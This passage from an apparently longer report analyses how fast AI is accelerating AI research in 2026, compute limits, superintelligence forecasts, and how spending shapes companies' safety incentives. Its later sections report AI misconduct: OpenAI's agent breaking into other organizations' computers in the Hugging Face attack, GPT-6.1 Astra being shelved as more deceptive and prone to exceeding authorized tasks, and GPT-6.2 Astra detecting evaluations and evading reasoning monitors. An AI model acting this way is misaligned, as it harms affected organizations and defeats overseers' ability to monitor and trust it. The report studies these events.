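The calculation also assumes that AI can do the whole job. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology: each chip supports more AI research, and AI can do more kinds of research tasks. The tasks depend on one another, so the ones that only people can do delay the rest. If people must still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can go at most ten times as fast. The Decoder reports that human review of AI-written code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. More code doesn't bring a matching increase in discoveries either. One argument in a discussion of an analysis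 by Kwa, a researcher at METR, was that faster coding lets a company test more ideas, but the company finds good ones about as often as before.

### Whether experiments would need too much compute

Even a million automated AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas. Skeptics of software-only acceleration think this requirement would stop the loop of AI improving AI. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so someone eventually has to pay for a large experiment. Others reply that researchers with unlimited time can replace many experiments with thought, by choosing tests more carefully and learning more from small ones.

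Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. When σ is zero, labor and compute are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and trucks. When σ is higher, extra labor can better make up for missing compute.

| σ | Research effort with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times the labor | Condition for acceleration without more chips |
|---|---|---|---|
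| 0 | 1× | 1× | Ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× | Ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | λ is more than twice β |
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 330× | λ is greater than β |

*Calculated from Whitfill and Wu's equations, with equal weight on labor and compute and no change in compute.*

When σ is below 1, extra labor soon stops helping. Progress could then accelerate only if each discovery made the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion.

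They tried to estimate σ from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years. If compute can easily replace labor, companies should have responded by buying far more compute per employee, and they did. This pattern gives a σ of 2.58, so labor and compute are good substitutes.

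Whitfill and Wu then repeated the exercise, measuring compute by the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest models. The price of a FLOP has fallen, but frontier models have grown so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment has risen faster than wages. Companies nonetheless spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if they couldn't do without those experiments. On this measure, the estimate of σ is about zero.

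The two estimates conflict because they are based on different assumptions about what researchers need. A clever workforce can get by with the chips it has if it needs raw computation, but not if it needs experiments near the size of the frontier model.

The data are too weak to choose between them. They cover only 27 company-years, and the headcounts include sales and operations staff. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu's later work suggests that final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending that year, which is hard to reconcile with that ratio. An error in the ratio would not affect the estimates if it stayed constant over time, but the estimate of zero could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed.

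### What companies and evaluators measured in 2026

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Anthropic, September 2026) proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI performs. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how the company produced its own figure. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 categories. Its AI, Claude, investigated how staff did the work in each category, and a separate copy of Claude rated each category on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

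By this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it.

The 26% is a share of the work and doesn't directly measure speed. If the other 74% limits the pace, handing a quarter of the tasks to AI may not make the next model arrive any sooner. Claude is also grading its own contribution, and using a separate copy as the grader only partly solves that problem.

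Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and based their public estimate of its progress on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5–2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

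METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this estimate and METR's analysis of bottlenecks, the part that bears most directly on the dispute over compute. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

The company had been more cautious in public, saying in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document said the true figure was plausibly above two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already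 have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Google DeepMind said in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that it saw no significant speed-up in its progress, Decrypt reported. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

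Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now heads Google DeepMind, sounded more impressed in an interview published on November 29. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he called self-improvement a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the pace of their release, with four versions in just over five weeks. AI now helps the lab's researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs, though he did not claim that the process runs without them.

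Both accounts could be accurate. AI's help may have replaced older sources of progress that were running out, leaving the overall rate unchanged. A company could also release models more often without improving them faster. But the October report is better evidence about the speed of progress, because it is based on a measured trend, while the interview is based on one executive's judgment.

### Whether AI can choose better experiments

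The benchmark *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) comes closest to testing whether thought can replace compute. It gave AI models eight open-ended research problems. The model being tested designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while the same coding agent wrote and ran the code for every model, so being a better programmer gave no advantage. Each run could use up to 40 hours of one H100's time and last up to 120 hours. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and compared the models with the best expert attempt at each problem.

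Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as human experts (95% range 1.15–4.37), so it needed less than half as much to reach the same score. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as human runs. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If the faster rate continued for another year, the same chips would support about 37 times as much useful experimentation as they do with human experts.

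That extrapolation is fragile, however. The final scores that models reach show no acceleration, unlike the speed at which they match the experts. The experiments are also tiny. They use 40 H100-hours, which cost $60–120 at the rental prices used earlier, while a frontier training run takes about 110 million H100-hours. Skill at choosing small experiments may not help much with questions about what happens at full scale.

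TasteVal also gives the models their problems instead of having them choose. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a skill closer to choosing problems by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% agreement among the researchers themselves and 50% for random guessing.

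### How much faster the researchers must be working

Cotra (2026) works backward from METR's estimate in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability also depends on training compute, so algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for them alone to double the overall pace. Cotra rounds this to two to three times because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

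Cotra then assumes that labor and experimental compute matter equally and that σ is 1. Research effort then rises with the square root of labor, so the improvement requires four to nine times as much labor. Ideas also get used up faster, which raises the requirement over time, so she arrives at roughly tenfold. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside the company.

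Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar speed-up of about 12-fold, but the match offers limited reassurance. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because people struggle to estimate such speed-ups accurately.

Cotra's reasoning somewhat weakens the compute skeptics' case. If σ were 0.5, with labor and compute weighted equally, no amount of labor could more than double research effort, so a 2.5-fold improvement would be impossible. But if the true acceleration was 1.4 times, the figure METR gets from all developers' models, algorithms would have had to improve only about 1.8 times as fast, which is possible even if σ is 0.5. A one-time shift of compute into reinforcement learning could also explain some of the gain.

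### What the dispute implies for spending

If experiments limit progress, capital spending sets the pace of research, and a cut delays superintelligence roughly as the proportional model predicts. If labor can replace compute, a cut causes a much shorter delay. Suppose a cut leaves a developer with half the chips it would otherwise have had. The developer can run only half as many AI researchers, but one more doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes up the loss. In the accelerating example above, that doubling takes six months at the start and less time later.

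Spending before AI can do AI research matters on either view, because developers are still using more compute to build such an AI. The two views differ most on how much a later spending cut would slow progress. By then the existing data centers might be enough to reach superintelligence, in which case a government or bond investors trying to slow progress by limiting construction would have acted too late.

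*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists resources other than experiments that could also run short: human labor, the compute to run AI researchers, the compute to train new models, and data. A developer with new algorithms still has to train a model with them, which can take months on a large share of its chips.

Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's head of strategy, has called self-improvement a "key part of the investment thesis" for the industry's capital spending, according to *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’*. Self-improvement could justify that spending even if AI can improve itself on existing chips. If labor and compute complement each other, millions of automated researchers make every chip more valuable, because each is used to test better ideas. If they are substitutes, a company still needs data centers to sell what the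 research produces.

More chips could also produce superintelligence even if individual AIs became no more capable. 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026) recounts an example from Genewein and colleagues in which a thousand copies of a human-level AI multiply tenfold each year, reaching 100 million after five years. If the copies shared what they learned and thought 100 times as fast as people, they would together count as a superintelligence. This route needs hardware, or large gains in efficiency, at every step.

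### Growth that can't last

Very fast growth in computing has to end, which affects when superintelligence is likely to arrive. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Gemini's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion of annualized revenue by July 2026. At eightfold growth, that figure would reach $51 trillion in mid-2029, more than 40% of the world's present economic output. Even at threefold growth, it would reach $24 trillion in 2031.

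So either AI transforms the economy within several years, or revenue growth slows and compute growth slows with it. If progress depends on compute, the chance of superintelligence arriving in any given year is highest while the build-out lasts.

Suppose nobody knows how much effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) superintelligence requires, and the requirement is equally likely to fall anywhere within the next 12 tenfold increases. Training compute has been growing about 4.5-fold a year, and algorithmic efficiency about 3.5-fold. Together they cover 1.2 of those tenfold increases each year, which gives a 10% yearly chance that superintelligence arrives. If spending then stopped rising, training compute would grow only 1.4-fold a year, through better chips. Algorithmic progress would also slow, and the yearly chance would fall to about 2.4%.

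| Period | Growth | Chance of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | Fast | 40% |
| 2031–2040 | Slow | 24% |
| After 2040, or never | Slow | 36% |

The 12 is arbitrary, and a different number would change all of these chances. The contrast between the periods depends less on that choice, because a year of fast growth covers about four times as much of the total as a year of slow growth, whatever the total is.

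Predictions of when the slowdown will start have a poor record, however. According to Epoch AI, the usual expectation was that revenue growth would fall from threefold a year to twofold, then to 50% and lower. Growth instead sped up, perhaps temporarily, as coding agents became good enough for everyday work. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* finds arguments for an imminent slowdown often unconvincing. A later slowdown would lengthen the period of high probability but not remove the contrast. Software-only acceleration could remove it, because progress would no longer depend on the build-out.

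### Current forecasts

The earliest dates come from extending recent trends. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year of November 2026. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Both calculations extend a trend of a year or less and assume that no bottleneck interrupts it. *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, combined the rapid growth in time horizons with an expected slowdown and gave a median forecast of three years until AGI, or about 2029.

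The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, became known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows around the end of that year. The group defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that the group had moved its forecast for superintelligence to 2034. The group's July proposal, which Axios' *First look* describes, asks governments to delay superintelligence until 2040, so that date is a goal rather than a forecast.

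In late 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, was that AGI would arrive in about 2033. The site's definition of AGI is unusual because it requires a system to assemble a model car, as well as pass difficult written tests and a long conversation with expert judges. A system that surpassed every human scientist could therefore fail to meet the definition because it lacked a good robotic hand.

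*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. The two questions describe almost the same event, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. The 2,778 researchers answered in 2023, before most of the progress described here.

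| Source | What it predicts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, naive extrapolation (November 2026) | Superintelligence | By late 2027 |
| Todd, extrapolation (November 2026) | AI doing nearly all of Anthropic's research | End of 2027 |
| *METR Time Horizons* (early 2026) | AGI | Median about 2029 |
| Metaculus (late 2025) | AGI, including a robotics test | Median about 2033 |
| AI Futures Project (January 2026) | AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2034 |
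| Survey of AI researchers (2023) | Machines better and cheaper than workers at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| Musk (January 2026) | AI smarter than any human | 2026 or 2027 |
| Amodei (June 2026) | Powerful AI | 2027–28 if scaling continues |
| Altman (February 2026) | Early superintelligence | Around 2028 |
| Hassabis (January 2026) | AGI | 50% by 2030 |

Company leaders give earlier dates than the survey, Metaculus or the AI Futures Project, partly because some leaders are predicting less capable AI. The other three forecasts also predate METR's findings about Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, those findings put progress several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, which its creators had by then abandoned as too fast.

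### How earlier forecasts did

In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the only group to overestimate it, and only slightly.

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that level by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year. Models had reached 94% by September.

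Forecasts of research speed have been wrong in the same way. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who often writes about automated research, had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

This record is a reason to doubt the later dates in the table. It supports the earliest dates less strongly, because Todd could score only things that had already happened, such as revenue and benchmark results. FrontierMath also tests the kind of checkable work on which AI has improved fastest. A forecaster who was too pessimistic about FrontierMath could still be right that large experiments, slow feedback or human judgment will delay the last steps to superintelligence. Forecasts of those last steps have also been too early, as Musk's missed dates show.

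## What the spending does to companies' incentives on safety

A developer that has agreed to rent computing power into the 2030s owes the money whether or not its next model passes its safety tests. If testers find a serious fault, the developer must keep paying while engineers fix it, and customers who don't want to wait can buy from a rival. Critics of the industry, and some of its leaders, worry that this pressure makes companies release models they would otherwise hold back.

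### Why large commitments might weaken caution

Anthropic has to pay its cloud suppliers for years, but its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Its income therefore depends on keeping its models at least as good as anyone else's. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company told investors it would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve recursive self-improvement.

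In principle, a computing bill that a developer must pay either way shouldn't affect its decision to release a model. Suppose a developer owes $3 billion a month for computing and can release a model now or fix it and release it in two months. It pays $6 billion over those two months in both cases, so by waiting it loses only the extra revenue the new model would have earned.

Infrastructure spending affects a company's safety incentives if the company might be unable to pay for it. The owners lose their whole stake in a bankruptcy, whether the cause is a disastrous accident or a missed payment, so a company close to bankruptcy has a strong reason to risk an accident by releasing its AI systems early.

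By this standard, Anthropic is under less pressure than its contracts suggest. Mowshowitz puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, a broader total than the $276.2 billion minimum it must pay, but also finds that it had $131 billion on hand and positive cash flow. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that it then raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. The cash on hand and the IPO proceeds would together cover about three quarters of the minimum payments.

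Competition gives even a company with plenty of cash a reason not to delay a release. If a new model would bring in an extra $24 billion a year, a six-week delay costs about $2.8 billion in revenue, and more if customers who leave during those weeks don't come back. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a "trap", according to Quartz.

### What a company loses in an accident

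Companies with more at stake also have more to lose from a serious accident. Let R be the revenue a company gains by releasing a model early, p the added chance of an accident that destroys the company, and V the company's value to its owners. An owner who cares only about money prefers an early release if

R > p × V.

Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in September 2026. If releasing a model early added a 1% chance of losing that entire value, OpenAI's expected loss would be $14 billion. The same risk would give a company worth $100 billion an expected loss of $1 billion. If each company stood to gain $5 billion from the early release, the smaller one would release the model, while OpenAI would wait because its expected loss would exceed the gain.

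But an accident could cost the public far more than the company is worth. If the damage came to $5 trillion, a 1% chance of it would be an expected loss of $50 billion. With $20 billion to gain, even the $1.4 trillion company would release the model, although the expected loss is larger than the gain. Lawsuits can't make the company bear the full loss, because a court can't collect more than the company has. Amodei wants AI companies to be liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, but doesn't think liability is enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points.

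Debt makes shareholders even less cautious. If a company has assets worth $300 billion and owes $280 billion, its shareholders have only $20 billion to lose.

The reply also depends on investors punishing a company for an accident. The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 doesn't support this. Basu notes that by the end of September, OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion. That same week, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models started breaking into other organizations' computers. An accident that killed people would probably bring a much harsher response, but no AI developer has yet had one large enough to test this.

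### What companies spend on safety

OpenAI made the industry's most specific promise about safety resources in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment*, it announced a new team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and said it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over the next four years.

OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, when the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had never given the team the 20% of computing power it had promised and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

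Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the share would have shrunk quickly, because the 20% applied only to compute secured by mid-2023. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. If "secured" meant roughly what OpenAI had running at the end of 2023, a fifth of that would be about 1% of its compute two years later.

Later promises have been less specific. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, the nonprofit foundation that controls it committed $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI, but set no deadline and didn't state how much would go to each. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the head of Anthropic writes that his company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks, but gives no number.

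No major developer is known to publish the share of its compute or budget that goes to safety, so outsiders can't tell whether safety work has kept up with capital spending. That share would be hard to define, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. A company could still report how much compute its safety teams use, which would at least reveal a broken promise like OpenAI's.

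### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which organized the call to prohibit superintelligence, also publishes the AI Safety Index, a regular report card. The institute's staff collect public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. A panel of independent experts then grades each company in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The December 2025 edition used 35 indicators.

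| Company | Overall grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI | D |
| Z.ai | D |
| Meta | D |
| DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

No company got better than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for preventing AI from escaping human control. All the companies were trying to build far more capable systems, and the panel found none of their plans for controlling those systems convincing.

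These grades don't suggest that heavy spending commitments make a company careless about safety. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grades despite promising to pay very large sums relative to their income, while Meta, which has a very profitable advertising business, got a D. But eight companies are too few to show a pattern, and the index gives companies credit for publishing their policies, which they can do without spending much on safety. The grades also predate the incidents and promises of 2026.

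### The call to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing AI, in case the world needed them. It did not ask for a slowdown itself. Its signers thought that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition prevented any one company or country from slowing down alone.

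Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Some critics replied that people this senior could simply stop, and others suspected them of wanting rules that would keep out new competitors. The AI Daily Brief thinks the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agent took about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, was almost certainly the main catalyst.

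On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet.

Amodei thought the 2023 proposals for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. Current models are far more informative. He believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

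1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer gives outside experts ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult without government support.
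3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones that each side can verify.

Under this plan, developers would keep training models but would have to take the time to make each one safe. Amodei also warned that democracies should not slow down by more than their lead over China, because Chinese projects would then pull ahead.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that other leaders endorsed the idea within hours. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. None of the three gave a target speed or a date. According to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, Altman said OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access, which was the most concrete promise of the three.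 The day before, he had told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial incentives were dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while Anthropic was ahead. A slowdown that preserved everyone's position would benefit the leader most. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, the plan was a bid for regulation that favored them.

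### The response from Trump and the markets

Trump rejected an AI slowdown, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). On September 14 he said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. He also described the push for AI regulation as a conspiracy that would benefit China.

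Amodei's third step depends on both the US and Chinese governments, and China's didn't welcome the proposal either. A foreign ministry spokesperson accused US companies of fearmongering, and *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that state media called the idea an American strategy to contain China.

The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip stocks, lost 5.9% on September 14, its largest one-day fall since July 1, according to 罗 (2026), in *特朗普抨击Anthropic CEO，称AI发展不能“踩刹车*. Nvidia fell 3.4%, and Coherent and Corning, which make optical components for data centers, each fell more than 12%. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost only 0.48%, and the security firm CrowdStrike rose almost 14%.

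Investors seem to have expected that slower AI development would mean fewer chip orders and more spending on security. But six weeks later, Amazon and Alphabet, which buy the chips, both told investors that they would spend considerably more in 2027. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued against a slowdown on September 15, urging developers to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

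### What companies have done since

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord on "super intelligence". It calls for internal controls, outside evaluators and board oversight, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu calls it deliberately light-touch. Amodei told reporters it was only a start.

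Anthropic has gone furthest. Its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, that the embedded evaluators had begun work, and he outlined a law that would include a speed limit on self-improvement. Anthropic had also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

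Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve later models. The company has paused the general release of new advanced models as well, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A comment under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) points out that Amodei's essay includes another costly step, moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to safety work.

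| Leader | Position on pacing in September | Company's known actions by December 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | Proposed it | Evaluators at work, six-week training delay, 14-day wait |
| Altman, OpenAI | Agreed, and promised evaluators | IPO put off, one model shelved |
| Musk, SpaceXAI | Agreed | Signed the accord |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Agreed with the direction | Google signed the accord |
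| Nadella, Microsoft | Supported evaluators but stressed spreading AI's benefits | Draft rules for models it develops from 2027 |

These measures are modest compared with the pace of progress. Time horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months, so a six-week delay is a little over a third of a doubling. The real effect is smaller because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. A company that trained four frontier models a year would wait a total of eight weeks to use them for research, but its staff could keep using older models.

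Still, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay also goes further than Mowshowitz expected. He took Anthropic's October filing to mean that the company would admit evaluators but would slow down only if the whole industry did. But Anthropic's cooperation with outsiders has been uneven. White reports that it chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing.

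### The model OpenAI held back

In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, even though it had hundreds of billions of dollars of computing contracts at the time. This is the best evidence against the argument that spending commitments pressure companies to release models despite safety concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorized, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

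This disproves the claim that such a company will always release what it has built, but it is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do in a harder case. The company still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and it went without the planned upgrade for only several weeks before releasing a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, and businesses might have refused to use it even if nobody at OpenAI had cared about safety.

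OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny when it made the decision, about two weeks after Altman publicly agreed to pace development and two months after the Hugging Face attack. A company under less scrutiny might be less careful.

The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, wasn't clearly safer either. It scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. According to its safety documentation, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), it showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

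A harder test would come if a developer suspected that a model customers liked was hiding something, while rivals were ahead and the fix would take a year. Safety and sales would then conflict, and the year's computing bills would be large. No developer is known to have held back a model under those conditions, though outsiders usually learn about a shelved model only if someone announces or leaks it. They may also never hear about a model that a company released over its staff's objections.

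### Whether slowing down would strand the data centers

Data centers would still be useful if companies slowed the development of new models, because the same chips can serve customers or do safety research. The spending therefore gives companies less reason to resist a slowdown than it would if the data centers became useless. How much less depends on how much extra computing customers would buy.

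Suppose a developer has the equivalent of 2 million H100s, slightly more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. It uses half to serve customers, 900,000 for capabilities research, and 100,000 for safety work. The safety figure is a guess, since no company publishes it. The developer's contracts will triple its compute to the equivalent of 6 million H100s within a year.

If the shares stay the same, customers get 3 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year. If the developer instead agrees to hold its capability research at 900,000 and raises safety work to 600,000, 4.5 million are left for customers, and their demand has to grow 4.5-fold instead of threefold to use them all. At the rental price of $1.50–3 an hour used earlier, the developer loses about $13,000–26,000 a year in rental income on each idle H100-equivalent.

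| Growth in customers' demand for compute | Idle H100-equivalents | Yearly cost of leaving them idle |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 million | $33–66 billion |
| 3-fold | 1.5 million | $20–39 billion |
| 4.5-fold or more | None | None |

Demand has recently grown fast enough, judging by frontier developers' revenue, which rose 4.7-fold in 2025. But revenue can grow faster than the need for chips, because a developer that makes its models cheaper to run can serve more customers with the same chips. Much of the growth came from better models, especially for coding, and slowing development would give customers fewer reasons to buy more.

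A gentler slowdown would be much easier to absorb. If capability research doubled over the year instead of tripling, 3.6 million H100-equivalents would be left for customers, only 20% more than without the slowdown. Companies could also use some of the surplus for safety, for example by running a second model to check every action an agent takes, which uses more compute as customers use more agents.

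The effect also depends on whether one company slows down or all of them do. A developer that slows down alone can rent its spare chips to others, as SpaceX does with Anthropic, but it may lose customers to better models, and the chips it rents out may speed up a rival's research. If every developer slows down, none loses customers to better models, but all have spare chips at once and rental prices fall. A general slowdown would therefore hurt an indebted chip-rental company like CoreWeave more than Amazon.

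Most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't belong to or serve frontier developers, so pacing wouldn't affect most existing machines. It would affect the data centers planned for 2028 and later more, because companies justify them partly by expecting much better models. Even for these, a six-week delay matters very little. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $2.1 billion on compute and infrastructure every six weeks. If final training runs account for 5–11% of that, as estimated for OpenAI, leaving their chips idle for six weeks would waste $100–230 million, far less than losing customers would cost.

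### Spending on elections

Companies can also protect their investments by influencing the law. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums), raised about $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes state AI laws it considers restrictive and supports a single national framework. In February 2026, the New York Times reported that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections to support candidates friendly to the AI industry.

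Anthropic announced that month that it would give $20 million to a group on the other side, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Industry groups had more than nine times as much money by these early figures, which leave out Public First Action's other donors and the money both sides raised later.

Political spending is tiny compared with the investments it might protect. At their 2026 rate, the four largest builders spend $125 million on capital projects about every hour and a half. If a company thought that a new law would delay a major model by six weeks, it could spend heavily on elections to prevent the law and still lose less than the delay would have cost it. Anthropic's support for regulation could serve its own interests too, if it already does what a new law would require and its rivals don't.

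The industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November elections despite their spending, while pro-safety groups did well, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). But Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the safety groups may have backed candidates who would have won anyway. Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need the signature of a president who had dismissed the case for slowing down.

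## How governments can oversee AI built at this scale

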